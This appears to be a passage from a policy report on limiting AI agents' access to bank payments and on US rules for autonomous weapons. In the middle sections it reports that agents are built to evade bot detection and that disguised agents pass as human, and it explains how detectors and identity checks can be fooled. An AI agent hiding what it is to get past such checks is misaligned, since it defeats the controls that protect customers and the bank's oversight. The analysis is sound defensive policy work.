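A legislature can choose among several designs, or combine them. The table applies each one to the customer whose agent tries to send $5,000.

| Design | What happens to the $5,000 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | The bank rejects it, if it recognises the agent | Customers who want an agent may share their passwords secretly |
| Read-only access | The agent can't send it | The agent can still leak what it reads |
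| Approval of each payment | The customer sees the amount and can refuse | She may approve without looking |
| Cap and payee list | The bank rejects anything over $500 or to a stranger | The agent can make ten payments of $500 |
| Separate funded account | The payment fails if the account holds less | An overdraft or automatic top-up removes the protection |
| Delay before settlement | The bank holds it while the customer checks | Some bills arrive late, and she may miss the alert |

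An outright ban is the simplest rule to write, but it depends on agent identity checks, since the bank has to know when it's dealing with an agent. It would also prevent people from using agents to pay small bills, where a mistake would cost little.

Read-only access works best through a channel that can't carry payments. Wells Fargo has one for sharing account information with outside companies, and its *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* explain how customers can end the sharing. If a customer gives a budgeting agent her ordinary password instead, the agent can also make payments, even if she only meant to let it read her account.

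A spending cap also needs a monthly total, and the bank has to prevent the agent from changing the cap or the payee list. A sensible rule would require the customer to approve any change to either on a device the agent doesn't control.

Banks already have some of the software they would need to limit AI agents' access. Wells Fargo's May 2026 agreement lets customers appoint delegates, each with their own username and password. Some delegates can only view an account, while others can also make specified transactions. A bank could give an AI agent its own capped delegate login, then cut off the agent without locking the customer out.

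A separate account is probably the best choice for a customer whose bank offers no controls on what an AI agent can do. She could move, say, $600 a month into an account with no overdraft and give the agent access only to that account. Her bank doesn't have to recognise the agent or understand her instructions. The most she can lose is the balance, unless the same login also opens her main account, which is common when both are at one bank. She also has to estimate her bills in advance, and the payment for an unusually high one will bounce.

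A delay gives the customer time to act, but it conflicts with a long effort to make payments faster. EU law requires banks to complete instant euro payments within ten seconds, so a legislature would have to make an exception for agents. The same law already lets customers set a maximum for instant payments, per day or per payment. UK banks can hold a payment for up to four business days, but only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, and a mistaken overpayment to the electricity company wouldn't give them such grounds. A delay that applied only to new payees and unusually large amounts would not affect most bills.

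For household bills, combining several designs seems better than relying on one. The agent could start with read-only access, then pay known companies up to a monthly cap and wait a day before paying anyone new. In the $5,000 case, the cap would stop the payment even if the customer was asleep. A ban makes more sense for savings and pensions, where a single error can cost years of income and few people need to make weekly payments.

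### Limits set by card networks and AI developers

A customer's protection also depends on how the agent pays. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the card networks voluntarily protect cardholders more than federal law requires. Cardholders owe nothing for unauthorised transactions and have extra rights to dispute a charge. Merchants fund these protections through the fees they pay on each card purchase.

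An agent told to find the lowest price may choose a cheaper payment method that lacks protections such as dispute rights, for example a new network run by a cryptocurrency platform. The customer saves perhaps a dollar or two and doesn't learn what she gave up until something goes wrong. A rule could require agents to use a method with dispute rights unless the customer has agreed to one without them.

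Zero liability wouldn't necessarily cover the agent's own mistakes. It applies to unauthorised purchases, and the bank that issued the card may say that the customer authorised the agent. She would then have to dispute the charge on another ground, for instance that the goods never arrived.

In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard both announced systems for purchases by AI agents. They replace the card number with a token, a substitute number tied to a particular agent, and let the customer control what the agent may buy. A stolen token is much less useful to a thief than the card number. The networks can enforce limits on what an agent may buy across many banks and merchants at once, but only for card payments, because transfers straight from a bank account don't pass through them.

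AI developers have set limits too. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it trained the model to refuse bank transfers and to ask before making purchases. A month later, Anthropic blocked financial websites in the test version of its Claude extension for the Chrome browser. Such limits can stop a payment before it reaches a bank, but a developer can remove them in its next release and has a competitive reason to do so. By November 2026, The Korea Daily was listing OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse among agents that can make purchases. A regulator that relied on developers' limits would have to recheck them with every new version.

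Merchants can also refuse purchases made by AI. Amazon has blocked purchases through Muse, and United Airlines says it will limit ticket purchases by AI, according to The Korea Daily.

#### ByteDance's phone assistant

Chinese tech companies had a similar dispute a year before the American banks did. In December 2025 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, released an AI assistant on a ZTE phone. The assistant could operate other apps by reading the screen and tapping, as a person would. Users soon reported that WeChat, a messaging app with a very large payment service, logged them out when the assistant used it. Press reports described this as a block, but Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no special action and that its existing security checks might have been responsible.

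ByteDance then switched off the assistant's use of WeChat and, within days, said it would restrict the assistant in banking and payment apps. The developer therefore imposed at least part of the limit on payments, though probably under pressure from the apps' owners.

An assistant built into the phone is a particular problem for banks because it uses the customer's own device and may be able to read a security code and press "approve". Strong customer authentication is based on the assumption that whoever holds the phone is the customer. A legislature could require phone makers to keep payment approvals on a screen that other software can't read or tap. This would protect customers at every bank, including small ones that can't afford to detect agents themselves.

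### The case against blocking

One good reason for customers to give AI agents access to their accounts is to earn more interest. Albu, citing figures from the investment firm Apollo, reports that the average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 in a checking account earns about $10 a year and could earn at least $330 if an agent moved the money to one of those accounts.

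A block would also harm some customers more than others. A customer who can't use a touch screen, or who finds a banking app too confusing, may depend on software to operate it. A bank's detection system can mistake that software for an AI agent. If the bank blocks it, the customer may have to give the password to a relative or carer, who could make mistakes or steal money. US disability law requires banks to make reasonable changes for disabled customers, and UK law imposes a similar duty, but it's unclear whether either would require a bank to accept an AI agent. A legislature could settle the question by exempting assistive software from any ban and requiring banks to offer delegate logins to customers who need help.

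The banks also have money at stake. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. Apollo's chief economist calculated that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings. They would probably not have to pay it on every dollar, as the economist assumed, because businesses need some of the money for wages and bills. But even a tenth of the cost would give the banks a strong reason to keep agents out.

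Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna* that some of the banks are building their own AI assistants while tightening the terms for everyone else's. Beliūnas reports that they are also negotiating to sell access to outside companies. If a bank would give an agent access for a fee, it can't be objecting only because agents are unsafe, although a paid channel could well be safer than a shared password.

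The banks still have reason to worry. They can't yet reliably tell an agent from its user, and a customer who loses $5,000 will ask the bank for it first. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu. Apollo's economist argues that agents could drain the cheap deposits that banks lend out, which would affect borrowers and the wider financial system. That is a reason to slow down large transfers out of a bank, whoever makes them, but not to block small payments by agents, such as paying a plumber.

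A legislature can keep banks from using safety as a cover for self-interest by applying the same rules to all agents. If outside agents have to work within a payment cap and a list of approved payees, the bank's own assistant should too. A bank that refuses an outside agent should have to give a reason, as European banks already must when they refuse a licensed payment company. Any ban should expire after banks have had time to build a capped channel. Otherwise, they could prolong the ban and protect their deposits by never finishing the channel.

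PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that US regulators were reviewing banks' liability policies for AI agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. If California stops banks from doing this, they will have to choose between covering the losses from agents' mistakes and keeping agents out. Many would probably keep agents out unless required to offer capped access.

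## Telling AI agents from people

A bank can't block AI agents, or hold them to a lower cap than people, unless it knows when an agent is acting. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports two industry leaders' view that banks didn't build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

A bank can detect agents by looking for signs of automation in how a visitor connects and behaves. Detection can catch agents that conceal what they are, but it also flags some people by mistake. Or the bank can require agents to identify themselves and prove who sent them. Identification is much more exact, but it only covers agents that comply.

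### Detecting automation

When someone opens a bank's website, the bank's software receives the network address they are connecting from, which suggests a person if it belongs to a home broadband line and software if it belongs to a data centre. The browser also reports details such as screen size, fonts and time zone, which together form a fingerprint of the device. A script on the page can record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Detection software combines these signals into a score, and the bank decides how high the score must be before it blocks the visitor or asks for more proof.

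Agents that run on a company's own servers are often detectable. For the study *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website and sent seven AI agents and 56 students to it. The browser of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac, but the agent pasted text with Ctrl+V, the Windows shortcut.

An agent in the customer's own browser is much harder to spot. It connects from her home, on her computer, with her fonts and her time zone. If she logs in before handing over control, it doesn't need her password. Three of the seven agents had identical fingerprints on a Mac, because their browsers reported the details of the machine they ran on.

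The remaining way to tell agents from people is by their behaviour. The agents and students booked a flight, went shopping and posted on a forum. Some agents pasted in whole answers, and those that typed averaged less than a hundredth of a second between keystrokes. The students typed far more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. The agents also scrolled in jumps. A classifier trained on these habits told agents from students almost perfectly, while a commercial detector from the internet company Cloudflare detected only one of the seven agents.

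A bank shouldn't expect to do as well. The researchers tested the classifier on about 109 student sessions, and even a perfect score on so few is consistent with a true error rate of nearly 3%. Undergraduates also probably type more alike than a bank's customers do.

Many detectors sort visitors only into people and old-fashioned bots. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) tested four such detectors on sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of them classified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the detectors caught every agent session. But the human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, whereas the agent filled in forms and read Wikipedia. The detectors may partly have learned to tell those tasks apart.

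The telltale signs in that study came from the automation software that operated the browser, not from the AI model's reasoning, so an agent built on different software might not show them. Developers can also disguise their agents. *FP-Agent*'s classifier labelled one disguised agent as human in all 30 of that agent's sessions, according to *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026). A regulator that relied on detection would have to keep retesting its detection methods against new agents.

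### An illustration: 10 million logins a day

Suppose a bank has 10 million logins a day, and agents make 1% of them. Its detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. The figures are invented, but a detector this accurate would be good.

| | Logins | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| People | 9,900,000 | 99,000 | 9,801,000 |

More than half of the flagged logins belong to people. The detector correctly classifies 99% of people, but people outnumber agents 99 to 1, so it wrongly flags more people than it correctly flags agents.

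If the bank blocks every flagged login, it turns away people 99,000 times a day and still lets in 5,000 agents. If one in ten of those wrongful blocks leads to a complaint call, the bank gets 9,900 extra calls a day. It could require a higher score before blocking a login, but then it would miss more agents. Some people may also be blocked every time they log in, such as those who always paste in their passwords or use assistive software.

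A step-up check inconveniences people much less than blocking them does. The bank asks a flagged visitor for fresh proof, such as a fingerprint on the customer's phone. If this takes 20 seconds, people lose about 550 hours a day in total, which is little when spread across 9.9 million logins. But the check has to be one that an agent can't pass. CAPTCHAs no longer qualify, because AI systems can solve them, as *aCAPTCHA* (2026) points out.

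A prompt on the customer's phone is better, though she may use it to approve a payment that her agent started. The bank then knows that she consents, but not who is operating the browser. That could be enough for a rule that requires a person to approve each payment, but not to enforce a ban on agents.

The step-up check also doesn't apply to the 5,000 agents that the detector missed. To cover them, the bank could ask everyone for proof before any step where a mistake would be costly, such as paying someone new. If one session in twenty includes such a payment, the bank would run 500,000 checks a day instead of 194,000, but the checks would no longer depend on the detector.

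A detector's flags are more often right when agents are more common. If agents made 10% of logins, the same detector would flag 950,000 agents and 90,000 people a day, so 91% of its flags would be right. It would also miss 50,000 agents a day.

In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) warn that traditional fraud models rely on patterns in human behaviour and become ineffective when AI agents initiate payments. A bank that treats automated behaviour as a sign of theft will raise more false alarms as more honest customers use agents. Davidovic and Tourpe propose verifying both the agent's identity and the authority its user gave it.

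### Making agents identify themselves

Suppose a customer's agent is paying the plumber's £300 bill and discloses that it is an agent. A full identity check on the agent, which the industry calls "know your agent", has five parts.

The agent needs an identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving one to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's conversation with it, rather than to each model. Thousands of the bank's customers may use the same model, so if a criminal hijacks one customer's agent, the bank can cut off that agent without blocking the others. The identifier can also link to information such as past incidents. An identifier alone would be easy to copy, so the bank also needs cryptographic proof that the stated issuer created it and that it belongs to the agent presenting it.

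The next step is to link the agent to someone who is legally responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry. The link needn't be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a good reason, such as a legal claim. A bank already knows who its customer is, so the name of the company operating the agent is often more useful. Davidovic and Tourpe suggest that regulators consider requiring financial agents to have verified identities tied to legal entities.

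The delegated credential then sets out what the agent may do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how to issue one by extending the technology behind "log in with Google" buttons:

1. The customer logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token describing her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider, and the agent gets a token of its own.
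3. She signs a third token, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when its permission expires.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the bank, which verifies them before it acts on anything the agent asks for.

Ordinary software must be able to enforce the limits. "Pay my usual bills" is too vague, so someone has to turn it into a list of payees, a cap of perhaps £500 a month and an end date. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could do this and that the user should then review the result, though they concede that the user may miss an error.

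Two payments that arrive at the same moment may each fit under the monthly cap but together exceed it. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes setting the money aside against both the per-payment and total limits before issuing a single-use credential.

A signature on each request protects it from being altered or reused. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a method for signing the messages users send to their agents, which a bank could also use for payment instructions. The sender signs a fingerprint of the message together with the time and a random number. The recipient rejects the message if the signature doesn't match, if the time is off by more than 300 seconds, or if the random number has been used before. A thief who intercepts a £300 payment instruction can't send it a second time, and can't change it to £3,000 without invalidating the signature.

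Finally, the customer has to be able to revoke the credential. If the bank checks with the issuer before every payment, the agent loses access at once. If the bank instead trusts each credential until it expires, an agent with a one-day credential could keep making payments for most of a day after the customer revokes the credential. Short-lived credentials reduce this risk, but they have to be renewed, which is awkward when the agent works while its user is asleep.

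### What a valid credential proves

A credential shows that someone authorised the request, but the agent may be behaving badly. An agent that a criminal has tricked with a fake bill still has valid tokens and signs correctly, so the bank needs the cap as well as the credential.

An agent's credentials also don't prove that an AI system is using them, since an ordinary script can use them too, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) observes. This matters little to a bank, because the script would only get the agent's limited access. But an agent that uses a person's login defeats the rule. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) says that agents often act indistinguishably from their users. The white paper, written for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online logins, calls for delegated access instead.

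Davidovic and Tourpe's note divides a payment into three layers, because an AI model can respond differently to the same request, while a payment system has to be predictable. In the first layer, the agent works out what the user wants and proposes a payment. In the second, where the note places the check, fixed rules test the proposal against the user's mandate, the limits and the agent's identity. The third settles the payment. AI can inform the rules in the second layer, for instance with a fraud score, but doesn't make the final decision there, so an agent can't persuade the system to approve a payment that breaks the rules.

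### Schemes on offer

The card networks are building parts of this system. Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Suite register agents and use cryptographic signatures to distinguish legitimate agents from malicious bots, according to Davidovic and Tourpe. Visa also has a Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets a merchant authenticate an agent, whereas AP2's signed mandates record what the user agreed to buy. A merchant would want both, because an authenticated agent can still exceed its instructions.

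Web Bot Auth is an emerging standard for websites in general. An agent signs its requests, and the site checks the signature against a registered key. Cloudflare already recognises agents that sign their traffic.

These schemes could compete. South's white paper warns that if each vendor invents its own form of agent identity, developers will have to connect to each one separately, and each will have its own weaknesses. It also finds that existing login standards work well in simple cases, such as when a user is present while her agent works, but may be inadequate when an agent acts long after she has left or hands part of the job to other agents. Each agent in such a chain should have no more authority than the one before it, but there is no settled way to ensure that.

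Much of the technology for verifying agents is still being tested. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) reported in June that the means of verifying agents had not kept pace with interest in them. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reported that in November, Visa, the payment companies BILL and Billtrust, and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys were running pilots. If a legislature required agent identity checks now, many banks would not have the means to comply. It could instead set a future deadline and require that the format be open to any developer.

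### Agents that don't declare themselves

Identification has an obvious weakness, since a fraudster won't register his agent. Wang and colleagues call the existing schemes "fundamentally voluntary" and add that even harmless operators don't always use them. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that developers had built concealment features into every open-source agent it examined, and that two of the agents were advertised as able to get past bot detection.

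Even honest users may hide their agents if declaring them brings only trouble. A bank that blocks every declared agent but misses many undeclared ones rewards concealment. To encourage users to declare their agents, Chan, Wei and colleagues propose that a service could open a separate channel for agents, make it faster and more reliable than the website, and limit how quickly anyone can act on the website. They think this may be urgent, because there will be less reason to use a special channel once agents can handle ordinary websites well.

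Supporters of identification reply that a gatekeeper can refuse anything that doesn't identify itself. In Loosemore's briefing, the rule is "No signature, no entry." This works well on a channel that only software uses. It would also suit an army, since the public doesn't need to log in to a launch system and the army can list every program allowed to send the system commands.

A rule of refusing undeclared traffic is hard to apply on a bank's public website, because people don't sign their requests either. Chan, Wei and colleagues make a similar point about services that deal with both agents and ordinary software. The bank would have to require every customer to prove she was a person, or at least to do so whenever she wanted to do something important.

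The second version seems workable. The bank could let any logged-in visitor see balances and pay familiar companies up to a cap. For everything else, it could require either an agent's credential or fresh proof from the customer. An undeclared agent might still get in, but it could do little more than a declared one. Loosemore recommends something similar, checking the evidence when an agent supplies it and limiting the action in any case. This approach still has gaps, since an agent may control the customer's phone, and people can lend an agent their fingerprints as readily as their passwords.

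Chan, Kolt and colleagues are more cautious about refusing agents without IDs. They suggest governments could have banks request IDs for large transactions, but they would still let those agents use services, perhaps at a slower rate. One reason for caution is that people who run a model on their own computer have no company to issue an ID. They suggest addressing this with a service like Let's Encrypt, which automated the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Without such a service, a rule meant to stop fraudsters could also force hobbyists to become customers of a large AI company.

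### The privacy cost of proving one is human

Both approaches require people to give something up. Wang and colleagues' detector used 418 details of the browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour. The browser details can help a company recognise the same person on other websites, and a record of how someone types might reveal a tremor. Customers rarely notice banks collecting this information, so a law that relies on detection should limit how long banks keep it and what else they use it for.

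Identifying agents can create a privacy risk. If Google vouches for a customer's agent at every service it uses, Google can see which bank, pharmacy and clinic the agent deals with. South and colleagues acknowledge this risk and discuss two ways to reduce it. The provider can give the customer a different pseudonym at each service, or the customer can hold a digital credential herself and reveal only the part that a service needs. Both make the system more complicated.

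Agents' IDs can also expose their users. A log of where an agent has been online is a fairly good record of its user's habits, and a thief could use it to pick out wealthy targets.

Ways of proving that a visitor is human differ in how much they reveal about that person. A passport scan reveals a name and date of birth, and a face scan reveals features that the person can't change after a leak. An anonymous credential can show only that a real person is behind the request. But anonymity makes the credential easier to sell. Chan, Kolt and colleagues expect people to hesitate before lending an ID, because the borrower could damage the owner's reputation. That deterrent is weaker if nobody can trace the ID to its owner.

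Checks on payments reduce privacy only modestly, because the bank already knows who its customer is. People would lose far more privacy if every website adopted the same checks. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and put some people in danger. A law on payments can avoid much of this harm by requiring checks only when money is about to move, and by forbidding banks to share the results with anyone else.

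## Restricting AI control of conventional weapons

An army knows which of its weapons use AI because it installs the software itself, whereas a bank often can't tell whether it is dealing with an AI agent. The army has to decide how much of an attack the software may carry out alone, and outsiders have to find out whether the army keeps to that decision.

### What armies gain from autonomy

Most attack drones in Ukraine have had a pilot, who watches video from the drone and steers it by radio. Jamming often breaks the link in the last few hundred metres, so both sides have fitted some drones with software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that an attack needed one or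 two drones instead of eight or nine.

Armies also want autonomy because it is fast and would let them use more drones. A crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and an army that needs a pilot for every drone can fly only as many drones as it has pilots. If software flew the drones and chose their targets, one person could send out fifty drones.

Bondar's figures support limited autonomy, in which the pilot still chooses the target. Armies can also avoid jamming without AI by steering a drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it, as both sides in Ukraine have done. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag, and every drone still needs a pilot. Only the arguments about speed and numbers are reasons to let software choose targets, and speed matters most in defence.

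### The humanitarian case against it

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, and on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Software can recognise a tank much more easily than an attempt to surrender. A soldier who gets this wrong makes one mistake, but a flaw in software can cause the same mistake on every drone that runs it. If a drone attacks a bus that nobody chose to target, a court may also struggle to convict anyone, because war crimes usually require intent.

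Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, and it wants a person to be able to supervise and intervene.

Human control does not protect civilians from an operator who wants to kill them. In 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by attacking civilians with drones in Ukraine's Kherson region. The pilots could see their victims on video, so a limit on autonomy would not have prevented the attacks. But a court could try the pilot and commanders responsible for each attack, and investigators could use the videos as evidence.

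### The Pentagon's directive

The main US rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. The January 2023 version requires that a weapon's design let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on US defence legislation, cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that this phrase requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but not to control it manually. Once deployed, the weapon can operate autonomously.

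The Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate", because a ship defending itself against missiles needs a different level of human control from a drone over a town. But it is hard to prove that a commander has broken a rule this vague.

The directive is more definite about review, requiring three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

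Some weapons don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, provided they have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by hitting equipment, such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers

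The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an "urgent military need". Congress has responded by requiring the Pentagon to tell congressional committees about a waiver within 30 days, brief them within 30 days of changing the directive, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon has to state how long it expects a waiver to last, but doesn't have to send an update if it lasts longer.

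Directive 3000.09 can change without a vote in Congress. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update it within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. Hegseth had written in a January strategy memo that "speed wins". A statute that simply told the Pentagon to follow the directive would let the Pentagon rewrite its own legal duties, so drafters should name a dated version or copy the wording into the law.

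### Three Senate bills

Several Democratic senators want to put limits into statute. Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. In June, Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, and Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act.

| | Slotkin | Schiff | Gillibrand |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human judgment and supervision | Weapons that fail its design rules | All autonomous weapons except listed defensive and non-lethal kinds |
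| Who must approve | The defense secretary in person, for a waiver of up to a year | Three senior officials jointly, before development and before fielding | An under secretary or someone of at least that rank, and Congress for any autonomous weapon not on the list |
| What records it requires | Test results and safeguards, sent to Congress with each waiver | Target data, the software's decision logic and operators' actions, plus a central store of incidents | Logs good enough for an investigation, and a certificate to Congress before fielding |

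#### Slotkin's waiver

Slotkin's bill would change the least. The Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin says it ensures that people authorise when and how autonomous weapons fire. The text is weaker, because it only adds "and supervision" to a phrase that the directive leaves undefined. A commander who sent a weapon to hunt for targets in a marked area and watched it on a screen might well comply. The bill does cite the version of the directive dated 25 January 2023, so a later revision of the directive wouldn't loosen the bill's requirements.

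To waive the rule, the secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required it and that the weapon was no more likely to act against the commander's intent than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. An amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives would require only an imminent threat to national security for a waiver.

Slotkin's comparison is a real but demanding test. Suppose trained operators make mistakes in 1% of attacks. To be 95% confident that the software does no worse, testers would need about 300 trials without an error. If those trials took place in a desert, they would need another 300 for a city. The Pentagon would also have to know how often its own operators make mistakes. Even with equal error rates, an army that attacked ten times as often because drones were cheap would make ten times as many mistakes.

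#### Schiff's design rules

The HALO Act covers any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that uses AI to recommend, prioritise or attack targets, so it would apply to a program that ranks targets for an officer. Each weapon would have to work within a set time, area and list of targets, and break off an attack if it couldn't stay within those limits. A named commander would be accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements", however much the AI had contributed. The bill assigns this responsibility to the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, who could be far from the fighting.

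The bill exempts roughly the same weapons from advance review as the directive does, but it would require review of defensive weapons that would fire over densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. It would also require a new review when the Pentagon materially changed a weapon's algorithms, mission or targets. This matters for AI because a software update can substantially change what an approved weapon does.

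Parts of the bill need redrafting. It exempts systems that must intercept a threat too quickly for a person to approve each shot, if nobody is likely to die. The list of exempt systems includes "unmanned aircraft systems", but Schiff presumably meant defences against them. Another clause requires the Pentagon to stop using any existing weapon that fails the rules "immediately", but also to provide any justification it has for continuing to use the weapon.

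#### Gillibrand's ban

Gillibrand's bill comes closest to a ban on connecting AI to weapons' firing controls. It would bar the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using any autonomous weapon that is not on a short list. The list leaves out one of the directive's exemptions, the defence of uncrewed vehicles, so an uncrewed ship could not carry an autonomous gun to defend itself against drones.

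For anything else, the Pentagon would have to ask Congress and explain why a weapon with a person choosing the targets couldn't do the job. Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years. The bill limits Senate debate to ten hours to speed up the vote, but either chamber could still block a weapon by doing nothing. That is a much stronger check than a notice sent after the decision. Waiting for Congress could also be dangerous in a war, and the bill gives the secretary no emergency power to use a banned weapon in the meantime.

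Gillibrand's bill also covers AI used for decision support. Before the military could use AI to recommend targets, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the system had passed realistic tests and that operators could override it. Whoever was accountable would need the training, information and practical ability to stop it.

#### A House alternative

Two Democrats and a Republican, Tom Barrett, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the House in July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of these weapons. Because of the "or", oversight alone would meet this requirement. The bill exempts missile defence.

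Its more original rule would require commanders, for five years after enactment, to verify any AI-generated target against a source that didn't use AI. This would catch some errors that an officer would miss by rereading the same screen. But drafters would have to define a non-AI source, since software may already have sharpened or sorted the satellite image the officer checks.

### The 2027 defence bill

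Stand-alone bills like these rarely pass, but Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, so the sponsors tried to get their wording into it. Slotkin expected the Senate Armed Services Committee to include hers in its draft, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. But the committee mostly followed a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and included substantial parts of Mark Kelly's *S. 4682*.

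The committee finished its draft on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a text that largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives the phrase some content. Weapons would need:

- supervision by human operators, who would receive adequate monitoring data
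- a way for them to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and create a store of reports on failures and near misses. It would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work against an enemy who adapts. That duty would achieve little if the office couldn't pay for the tests, and the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

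Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft doesn't address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still skip the review. The House draft, which they found much less detailed, would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy, including procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force.

On 8 December 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a negotiated text based on the committee's bill and the one the House had passed on 22 July. Anyone applying it should compare it with sections 1647 and 1653 of the Senate's *S. 4784*, which deal with autonomous weapons and human oversight of force. If the final act includes those design rules, Congress would have a standard to hold the Pentagon to, but if it has only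 the House draft's wording, the Pentagon would write most of the standard itself. In either case, questions about the waiver need clear answers, because an official who can secretly waive a rule may be able to avoid it without violating it.

### A drone that loses its link

Suppose an operator sees a military truck on a road, marks it on her screen and orders a drone to attack. When the drone is 800 metres from the truck, a jammer cuts the link. The drone's software keeps the truck in view and completes the attack. At 30 metres a second, this takes about 27 seconds, during which nobody can call the drone back.

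| Rule | Does it permit the attack? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, without senior review if the drone has no autonomous mode | The operator selected the truck |
| Slotkin's bill | Yes | A person judged the target, and the drone follows the directive |
| Schiff's bill | Yes, but the drone may need advance review | After losing its link, a drone may attack only what an operator has already selected |
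| Gillibrand's bill | Yes, once the Pentagon has certified this type of drone to Congress | The bill counts homing on a selected target as semi-autonomous |
| The House bill | Probably | The operator approved the attack |
| Senate committee draft | Unclear | Nobody can intervene or take manual control during the last 27 seconds |

Schiff's bill may require a review because it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human action. The directive and Gillibrand's bill cover only weapons that can both select and engage targets without it. The drone engages the truck with no further human action, so it fits Schiff's definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Most homing missiles would too. Changing "or" to "and" in his definition of an autonomous weapon would solve this.

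The case is much harder if the truck passes behind a barn, another truck comes out, and the software follows the wrong one. The drone then attacks something no operator selected, although nobody planned it and the operator may never find out. A drafter could require the drone to abandon the attack if it loses sight of its target for more than a second, or if it hasn't struck within 40 seconds of losing the link. An army at war would resent this requirement because some drones would abandon attacks on real targets.

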